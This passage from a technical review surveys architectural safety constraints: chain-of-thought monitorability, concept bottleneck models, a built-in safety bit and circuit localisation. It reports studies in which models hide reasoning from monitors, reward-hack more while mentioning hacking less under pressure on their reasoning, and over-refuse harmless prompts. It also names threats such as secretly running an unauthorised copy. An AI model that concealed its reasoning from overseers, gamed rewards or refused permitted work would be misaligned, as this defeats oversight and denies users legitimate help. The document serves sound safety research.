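It is an open question whether leading developers will switch to purely latent reasoning. Engels and colleagues note that developers have an incentive to switch because reasoning in text loses information, but that pretraining makes models so good at reasoning in language that switching would probably take a lot of further training.

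Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make reasoning easier to monitor by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and performs equally well. They call the extra compute this requires the "monitorability tax".

For example, suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model with 20 billion parameters needs 10,000 tokens. The compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the ratio is

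(20 × 10,000) / (100 × 1,000) = 2

and the tax is 100%. These figures are invented. The tax also isn't the price of the bottleneck itself, because both models are ordinary transformers. It is the price of making more of the reasoning pass through the bottleneck.

A developer could limit this extra compute by sending only some requests to the smaller model. If 1 in 20 went there, and all requests would otherwise take similar amounts of compute, the total would rise by about 5%. But someone would have to identify in advance the requests on which hidden reasoning would be dangerous. It's also possible that no smaller model performs equally well on some tasks, particularly those that depend on obscure facts a small model never learned.

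### Requiring text only at certain points

An ordinary transformer must pass through the text bottleneck after every token, which may be far more often than a monitor needs. A model could instead reason in vectors and produce text only at chosen points. For this to constrain the reasoning, the text must be the only thing the model carries past each point, just as a Lipschitz bound holds only if every route through the network is constrained. If a model explains itself before making a payment but keeps its internal state, the payment can still depend on reasoning that the explanation leaves out. For the same reason, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* assigns a high depth to a model that writes text alongside latent reasoning.

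Suppose a model takes 1,000 latent steps, but after every 50 it must discard its internal state and continue from text alone. Its opaque serial depth would be one-twentieth of what it would be without these interruptions, but still 50 times that of a model that writes a token at every step. The closest tested example is DiffusionGemma, which revises each canvas up to 48 times but passes only finished text to the next. Its developers chose this design to generate text, and nobody tested how performance and monitoring change with how often the model must continue from text alone.

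Requiring latent-reasoning agents to communicate in text is so far only a proposed safety constraint. If agents exchange only text, a group of them has no greater opaque serial depth than its deepest member. Redwood Research would prefer developers to avoid deep latent reasoning altogether, but suggests banning unreadable communication between agents as a fallback. Depth alone would not show the benefit of this ban, because it is nearly the same for a thousand latent-reasoning agents whether they exchange text or vectors. Redwood therefore also proposes measuring the total computation in the largest group of models not separated by text. This could be 1,000 times as large for the agents that exchange vectors as for a single agent.

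Developers face a similar choice with memory. Saving activations increases a model's opaque depth, but saving notes as text doesn't. Redwood discusses a looser rule, also untested, that would allow unreadable memory if a model updated it only about once a day or once a week, on the grounds that slow loops are less worrying than fast ones.

Another proposal, for high-stakes uses, is to have a second model reword the reasoning before the first model continues from it, removing details that have no clear meaning to people. If performance stayed the same, the reasoning probably didn't depend on those details. Rewording everything would take a lot of computation, because the first model would have to process the new text from the beginning each time. Redwood therefore suggests rewording sparingly, for instance in important security applications. But occasional rewording gives much weaker assurance,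 since it doesn't constrain the reasoning in between. The existing evidence concerns performance. Redwood cites a study in which rewording moderately reduced it, and an Anthropic test in which a model trained on reworded reasoning did about as well as one trained on the original.

The ordinary bottleneck is already selective in one respect, because a model has to write out its reasoning only when a task needs more serial steps than fit into one pass. In a July 2025 paper, Emmons and colleagues gave models tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought, and found that the models struggled to succeed while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. Redwood hopes that the most dangerous projects, such as secretly running an unauthorised copy of a model, also require long planning, but a harmful action that takes little thought need not appear in the text.

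These proposals and experiments differ in their models and goals, and none of them compares requiring readable text at every step with requiring it only at selected steps on the same task. The claim that the selective requirement would reduce capability less therefore rests on the general argument that a looser constraint permits more. The resulting loss of safety has not been measured either.

### A readable channel can still mislead

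An architecture can force information through text, but it can't ensure that the text accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Developers train each intermediate value in a concept bottleneck to match a concept that people have named, whereas a chain of thought can contain any words that help the model reach a good answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative anyway: pretraining on human writing gives words their ordinary meanings, and later training has so far changed those meanings little. Both reasons depend on how developers train the model, which the architecture doesn't determine.

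Training can weaken the link between text and behaviour. Some models learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, estimates what happens when training acts directly on the chain of thought, using a small run that was not part of any production model:

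| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement even though hacking had increased.

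In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from one small run of each kind. The pressure changed only what training rewarded, so the model's opaque serial depth did not change. Redwood deliberately excludes such effects of training from its version of the measure, because nobody can predict them before training.

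The bottleneck can also weaken as models improve, even if the text remains accurate, because a better model can do more within each pass. The UK's AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. In the technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

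The cause of Astra's improvement is disputed. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) writes that safety researchers have complained that the model reasons less in visible text. Some reports suggest that it is a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research considers this consistent with Astra's computation being two or three times as deep as that of the models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

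Greater depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI found in November 2026 that base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought. A limit on depth therefore doesn't fully determine how much a model can work out without writing it down, so a limit that was adequate for one generation of models may be too loose for the next.

Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, whose title sums up its finding. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. AISI's tests show that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they still struggle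 to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

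## Predictions that must pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a much stricter channel than a chain of thought. Its designers choose a list of concepts in advance, train one part of the network to score each concept, and let the rest of the network see only those scores. If g turns an input x into concept scores, and f turns the scores into an answer, then

answer = f(g(x))

The input x can affect the answer only through g(x). The constraint is uniform in that every prediction must pass through the concepts, although it restricts only one layer. How g computes its scores is as opaque as in any other network.

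Suppose a network grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3. It scores three concepts between 0 and 1, and its final layer computes

severity = 0.2 + 1.5 × joint narrowing + 1.0 × bone spur + 0.5 × calcification

With scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the grade is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.4, and half of it comes from the narrowing. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.5. An ordinary network has no single number the radiologist could change to make this correction.

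### The first results

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck was trained in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together, so errors in the final answer also shape the concept scores. The standard network used for comparison had the same layers but did not use the concepts, so the comparison is direct.

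| Training | X-ray grading error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. On bird photographs, it increased error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The sequential network got only 3.4% of attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes, that means about four mistakes per photograph.

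On the X-rays, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%.

### Incomplete lists and hidden information

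Three yes-or-no concepts have only eight combinations, so a network that predicts from them alone can distinguish at most eight kinds of input. A longer list allows more distinctions, but two species that differ only in a feature missing from the list still get the same scores, so the network can't tell them apart. The problem is far worse for language, since nobody can list everything that helps to predict the next word.

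Networks can compensate for an incomplete list of concepts by packing extra information into the concept scores, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Suppose that score is 0.93 when the team's name is visible and 0.91 when it isn't. Both values mean that the person is young, but a final layer with a weight of 100 turns the difference into two points. This makes the answer more accurate, but the explanation is false because it attributes the effect of the team's name to the person's youth. Accuracy tests don't expose this, since both the concept and the answer may be correct.

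One way to detect leakage is to ask whether a predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. *CBM-Bench* (2026) computes, for each concept,

leakage = max(0, I(predicted concept, answer) − I(true concept, answer)) / H(answer)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and I is the number of those bits that knowing the concept removes. If half the photographs show men, H is 1. If age says nothing about sex, the true concept removes 0 bits. If the hidden signal always gave away the person's sex, the predicted concept would remove 1 bit and the leakage would be 1, the maximum.

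Correcting the concepts is a more practical test. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray network with little weight on predicting the concepts accurately, and replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The final layer had evidently learned to use other information in those scores. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports a similar failure on another dataset, where standard bottlenecks were very accurate but corrections were ineffective.

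Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.93, but it also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as a score of 0.5 for a wing that is half hidden. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc remedy. To ease the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, researchers proposed concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector instead of one number. The same paper warns that these models tend to increase leakage and may be less interpretable than standard bottlenecks.

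### A route around the concepts

A designer can instead accept that the list is incomplete and add a side channel, a second route through which the network can pass any information. Koh and colleagues warned that this undermines corrections. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to 0 but the side channel also carries signs of a spur, the grade may hardly change.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built language models both with and without such a channel. The models that sorted texts into categories had none. They were based on the small language model RoBERTa and used between 208 and 476 concepts proposed by ChatGPT. They scored within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa on all four datasets, and slightly better than it on two.

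However, part of this accuracy may come from how Sun and colleagues labelled the concepts. They used an automatic method to score how well each concept fitted each text, then set the score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different category from the text's correct answer. A favourable review that complains about the price would therefore train the network to treat "overpriced" as absent. This step raised accuracy by about 3.6 points on average, but it also made the concept labels depend on the correct answer, which creates a risk of leakage.

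Writing text requires far more information than a few hundred concepts can hold, so for that task the researchers added a side channel to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The concepts were the categories of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology news. To keep the side channel from replacing the concepts, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the category from the channel's contents, and trained the channel until the classifier did no better than chance.

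They then turned up one concept and checked whether the model wrote about it. For news, it did so 85% of the time with the extra training and 52% without it. For encyclopedia topics, the figures were 76% and 21%. The named concepts detected their topics almost perfectly in both versions, so a concept may detect a topic well and still have little influence on what the model writes.

Sun and colleagues describe their model's writing as similar in quality to that of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. They measured quality by the perplexity that a separate model assigned to the generated text, and their model did better on one dataset and worse on three. On business reviews, its perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model. They argue that such differences are harmless because broken text scores around 500, but that is a low standard for a claim of equal quality.

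### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has taken the approach much further with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that it trained from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. An automatic pipeline labelled the training text with about 33,000 concepts. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal vector h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns about 100,000 unnamed concepts on its own. The remainder is whatever the other two parts leave over, so the three always add up to h, and the layer blocks none of the information in h when the model is in use. Training encourages the model to use the concepts by randomly switching off some of the remainder and rewarding accurate reconstruction of h from the concepts. To limit leakage, Guide Labs also replaced the predicted concepts with the correct labels at least half the time during pretraining.

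Because the output layer is linear, anyone can calculate exactly how much each part adds to the score of a possible next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* measures the share that comes from concepts as

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

The share was 85.1% after pretraining and 89.3% after instruction tuning, so between 11% and 15% bypassed the concepts. But these figures count the unnamed concepts as explained, although nobody chose their meanings in advance. The formula also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the share is 95%, even though the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

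The remainder seems to matter more in training than afterwards. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, reports that deleting it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the developers compared designs in smaller models, training without it reduced capability so much that they kept it.

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, the developers trained ordinary and diffusion language models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed penalty, but the fitted curves support this less clearly. For ordinary language models, adding the layer lowered the estimated irreducible loss from 1.86 to 1.19, although no layer can make the text itself more predictable. The developers point out that the concept list is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of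 the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This handicaps the small models and makes the curve look too steep. The experiment gives no sign that the penalty grows with scale, but it leaves the size of the penalty at 8 billion parameters uncertain.

Comparisons with other models can't settle this, because the models differ in data and training as well as architecture. The models below used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B.

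| Model | Average of seven tests, base model | Average of six tests, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B competitive. That is fair for the base model given its compute, but the instruction-tuned version is about 18 to 22 points behind the three strongest models, all of which are old by late-2026 standards.

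Amplifying a concept inside the model also controlled its text no better than asking for the concept in the prompt. A language model graded the generated text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed a chosen concept and how well it read. After pretraining, the combined score was 1.02 for amplification and 1.16 for prompting. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to amplification, which raised the amplification score to 1.15, still slightly below the earlier prompting score.

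### A single safety bit

A developer who only wants to know whether a model classifies a request as dangerous does not need 33,000 concepts. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) adds one explicit safety bit to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Halfway up the network, a new module reads the whole prompt and sets the bit to 1 for "safe" or 0 for "unsafe". The upper layers receive this bit along with others that have no assigned meaning. People can read the safety bit or set it themselves.

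Feng and colleagues trained the model in two stages. First, they froze the original model and taught the new module to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them safe. Then they paired each of 9,000 harmless prompts with both a helpful answer and a refusal, setting the bit to 1 for the answer and 0 for the refusal. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, the upper layers could only learn which response to give by relying on the bit.

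The table compares the result with the original model and with a version fine-tuned on the same helpful answers but without the bit. The first two rows use XSTest, a set of harmless and harmful prompts with similar wording. Attack success is an average over three sets of harmful questions and four ways of asking them.

| | Original | Fine-tuned, no bit | With safety bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 42.0% | 55.0% | 99.5% |
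| Harmless prompts answered | 94.8% | 84.8% | 32.8% |
| Attack success | 24.1% | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.2% | 45.6% | 41.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 36.1% | 33.6% | 24.0% |

The model refuses nearly everything harmful, but it also refuses two thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts, including a question about how to "kill a Python process". XSTest's prompts are designed to provoke such mistakes, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer of them. Still, part of the low attack success rate must come from over-refusal. One attack, which adds a misleading ending to the prompt, succeeded about 20% of the time on one of the three prompt sets, compared with 6% for the fine-tuned model without the bit.

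That fine-tuned model is a weak baseline because it wasn't trained on the 18,000 unsafe prompts used to train the safety bit. A separate filter trained on those prompts and placed in front of the original model might block as many attacks without affecting the model's mathematics. Feng and colleagues did not test such a filter, so their results don't show that the bit has to be inside the network.

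Sun and colleagues had earlier built a similar switch into Llama 3 8B, with two neurons to detect harmless and harmful requests and two to control the response. It recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy on its own test set. A high score of this kind is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar wording, because the safety bit also separated safe from unsafe prompts cleanly on test prompts from its training sources but failed on XSTest.

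### What the bit explains

Setting the bit to 0 makes the model refuse every request. With the bit set to 1, the model behaves much like the original and still refuses 39% of the harmful prompts. The bit explains only some of the refusals because the original model's tendency to refuse survives in the other weights.

Feng and colleagues call the module an information bottleneck, but most of the information must go around it. While writing, the model picks all of the module's bits except the safety bit at random, yet it gives the same answer every time to a question about the capital of France. One safety bit and some random ones can't carry that question, so the upper layers must get it directly from the lower ones. The safety bit works as a switch, and it would give no warning if the model planned a harmful response to a harmless prompt.

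Steerling-8B covers much more because it can break down the score of every token it writes, including tokens unrelated to safety. But that breakdown helps expose a harmful plan only if the list of named concepts includes one for the plan, and the plan doesn't affect the score through the unnamed concepts or the remainder. The full list also required labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, compared with 36,000 prompts for the safety bit.

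The two models differ in size, training and purpose, so any comparison of their drawbacks is indirect. The safety bit shows that a narrow constraint can still hurt performance. It explains a single decision, yet the modified model lost a third of its score in school mathematics. Fine-tuning without the bit accounts for only about a fifth of that loss. Feng and colleagues suspect that the rest comes partly from the lack of mathematics in the training data and partly from the module itself. If they are right about the data, a better mixture would recover some of the loss without changing the architecture.

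## Finding which parts of a model a property belongs to

Feng and colleagues could choose where to put their safety bit because they were adding it to the model. A developer who wants to constrain something a model has already learned first has to find the components responsible for it, preferably without including any that other tasks also need.

### Removing and swapping components

Ablation needs only a model and some prompts, and scores each component by how much the output changes without it. Testing every component takes one run per component for each prompt, so testing the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs. The score also depends on the value that replaces a component's output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes a different amount of the relevant signal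 on each prompt.

Activation patching gives more control because it replaces a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. It needs pairs of similar prompts with different answers and takes as many runs as ablation. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the answer becomes "John". Researchers usually measure the gap between the two answers' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. A gap of 4 makes one answer about 55 (e^4) times as likely as the other.

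Suppose the gap in favour of "Mary" is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Researchers run the corrupted prompt again but give one head the activity it had on the clean prompt, and the gap rises to 2.5. The share of the effect that this head restores is

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

The reverse test puts the head's corrupted activity into the clean run. If the gap then falls only from 4 to 3, the head accounts for 1/6 of the effect, or 17%. Both figures can be right, because the rest of the model is in a different state in each run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two results differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the other components. In this example, the term is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5.

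They also ranked attention heads by each test. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a task of matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, where the paired prompts differ by one word. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation was only 0.10 on a task about comparing years.

### Necessary and sufficient components

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. Two heads are enough to show how far these can come apart:

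| | Remove one head from a clean run | Restore one head in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |
| Both heads are needed | The behaviour fails | Nothing changes |

If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating them one at a time gives each a score of zero, but ablating both destroys the behaviour. Testing every pair would reveal this, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three.

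Effects in real models aren't additive either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage on the task with Mary and John than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit. With those 26 ablated, the remaining heads must on balance have pushed the output towards the wrong name.

Researchers usually look for circuits, which are sets of components sufficient to produce a behaviour. When either of two attention heads is enough, the smallest circuit contains only one of them, so a safety constraint on that circuit leaves the behaviour intact. To disable the behaviour, a developer also has to find the backup heads.

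### Estimating many effects at once

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who compared search methods in *MIB*, found exact patching too slow for larger models. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every component, which is how fast the gap would change if that component's activity changed slightly. The estimate is then

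effect ≈ (clean activity − corrupted activity) × gradient

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, whether the model has a hundred components or a million.

The estimate fails when the gradient at one point is unrepresentative. Suppose the gap equals a component's activity x up to a maximum of 1, and x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 1, but the gap no longer changes with x at x = 3, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With five points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), the gradient is 1 at the lowest and 0 at the others, which gives an estimate of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. More points would bring the estimate closer to 1.

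Mueller and colleagues used five points, which makes the search take about five times as much compute. A variant that repeats the process for each layer takes 60 times as much in a model with 12 layers. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends integrated gradients as its default.

A learned mask turns the search into a training problem, as did the switches Gao and colleagues used to find circuits. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give each component an adjustable score. At each training step, they choose at random how many components to keep. The highest-scoring components keep most of their clean activity, and the rest receive mostly corrupted activity. Training then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. This produces a single ranking, from which researchers can take a circuit of any size. In some of the experiments this took 5,000 training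 steps, regardless of the number of components. Older mask methods need a separate mask for each circuit size, and covering all the sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

### Looking for better units

All of these methods rank predefined components. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neurons, heads and layers are poor units. Neurons and heads both mix unrelated functions, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

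Weight decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their small model, tries to find better units. It writes the weights as a sum of simpler pieces,

W = W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …

chosen so that only a few pieces matter for any one input. Decomposition starts from a trained model and ordinary text, without paired prompts, and produces a new set of components. Finding the pieces is itself a training problem, so it costs far more than patching a few prompts, and researchers still have to ablate the pieces to learn which behaviours depend on them.

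Ahmad and colleagues used a method that takes less compute because it doesn't require running the model. They split weight matrices into directions using standard matrix algebra, and labelled each direction by the words it would make more or less likely. They then tested directions related to truth on judging whether statements are true. Some had no effect on the verdict and others worked against it, so a meaningful label is weak evidence that a direction causes the behaviour the label seems to describe.

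### Backups and counterweights

The case of two interchangeable heads has a counterpart in real language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the most likely next word, and how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. On most prompts and in most layers, the score fell by less than the layer's output had directly raised it. They had expected the opposite, because ablation also disturbs the later layers.

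In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the leading word's score, also lowered it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random units.

Later measurements show that self-repair can badly mislead a search. Three heads in GPT-2 small help write the name "Mary" in the example about the store. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the original gap of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

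Standard patching scores can reverse the order of importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that standard patching scored the backups 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. When they also held later components at their original values to stop them from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring each head's effect with the main heads in place and again with them removed, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes two runs per candidate. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing and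 not just on the amount of damage.

The ranking's average precision was still only 0.56, meaning that on average 56% of the heads ranked at least as high as a given backup were backups themselves. Constraining enough heads to catch all the backups would therefore affect many others. The method also requires knowing the main heads in advance. However, in all eight models other than GPT-2, adding the heads it picked made circuits more complete than adding random heads did.

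*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, compensation restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers contributing more. Compensation also occurred when compression only weakened the heads, which is closer to what a mild constraint would do.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. Suppose a head adds 3 to the gap and a later neuron subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, leaving 2. Ablating the head lowers the gap by 2 instead of 3, as if something had repaired the difference, but the neuron has only lost what it was opposing. They call such a neuron a counterweight. To test this, they varied the strength of the main signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and fitted

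contribution = own part + γλ

where γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 directions in four models, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between, which a component that switched on suddenly would not produce.

If this explanation holds generally, it would make targeted constraints more practical. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can't be distinguished from an irrelevant component until the main components are removed, whereas a counterweight is already active in the intact model. The strength of the coupling had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a measure that Ahmad and colleagues calculated from the weights alone. But they had selected the directions for their connection with truth, and the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of the signal.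 On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all as counterweights, so some real backups may still exist.

Components also interfere with each other during normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The later layer adjusts how strongly it corrects based on the earlier layer's output, so weakening the earlier layer also weakens the correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. Many localisation studies use GPT-2, so their findings about compensation may not carry over to newer models.

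### Whether a location tells developers where to intervene

Accurately locating a property in a model can be of little use for changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helps with editing it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they added noise to the name "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the probability came back.

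They compared these localisation scores with the success of ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the localisation score raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME, edits worked slightly worse for facts that seemed to be stored there.

One plausible reason is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place that stores it. A constraint that removes a capability cannot work that way, so the result does not apply directly to it. However, Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts and several other kinds of change. Localisation predicted success only for a task they had designed to resemble the localisation procedure, and even then the choice of layer predicted it better. A developer therefore has to test the constraint itself at the chosen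 location, because a high patching score doesn't show that constraining the component will work.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* tests search methods on simple tasks, including the one with Mary and John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method supplies circuits of different sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections. The benchmark replaces all activity outside the circuit with corrupted activity and calculates the share of the gap that survives, as in the patching example. A share of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Each method is scored on its average share over all sizes, where higher is better, and on the share's average distance from 1, where 0 is best.

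The table gives the distance score. The last row comes from a competition in which one team averaged the results of four methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
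| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The faster estimates often did better than exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and partly because it tests one connection at a time. Arad and colleagues found that the best method in the competition depended on the score used.

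That dependence became more obvious in 2026. The learned mask from Arora and colleagues ranked first on the public leaderboard, averaging 5.6 on the score where higher is better, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A share of 1 matches the full model, so 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the model did, probably because they left out components that suppress the right answer. Such a circuit is useful for finding what promotes a behaviour, but it is misleading as an account of how the model works.

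In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their learned mask with an older one by Arora and colleagues on 12 combinations of model and task, using circuits made of whole components. On average, the new mask's circuits were at a distance of about 0.24 from the full model, and the older mask's at about 0.92. But the older mask recovered more of the behaviour with very small circuits.

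In that paper's more relevant test for targeted constraints, researchers remove the components a method has found. The score is the damage to the intended task minus the average damage to other tasks, with most weight given to small sets of heads. Exact patching scored 0.47, the new mask 0.48 with one setting per model, and attribution patching with integrated gradients 0.29. A method that is good at finding working circuits can thus be poor at finding parts that a developer could constrain without harming other abilities. The new mask's main advantage over exact patching was speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes instead of 97. The mask was slower than exact patching on smaller models.

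Artificial test models may also make these methods look more reliable than they are. Some benchmarks use transformers that researchers compiled from short programs, so the true circuit is known. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 99 of 129 such programs had no measurable interactions between components. Real models are hard to search because their components do interact.

### Which safety properties have a known location

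Refusal of harmful requests is one of the few safety properties that researchers have located. Arora and colleagues compared two Llama models before and after instruction tuning and ranked the weight changes by their importance for refusal. Changes to about 2% of the weights in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 1% in the 8-billion-parameter model, accounted for most of the refusals. Those changes had little effect on general knowledge or school mathematics. Earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction in the residual stream, which is compatible with this finding because many weights can contribute to one direction.

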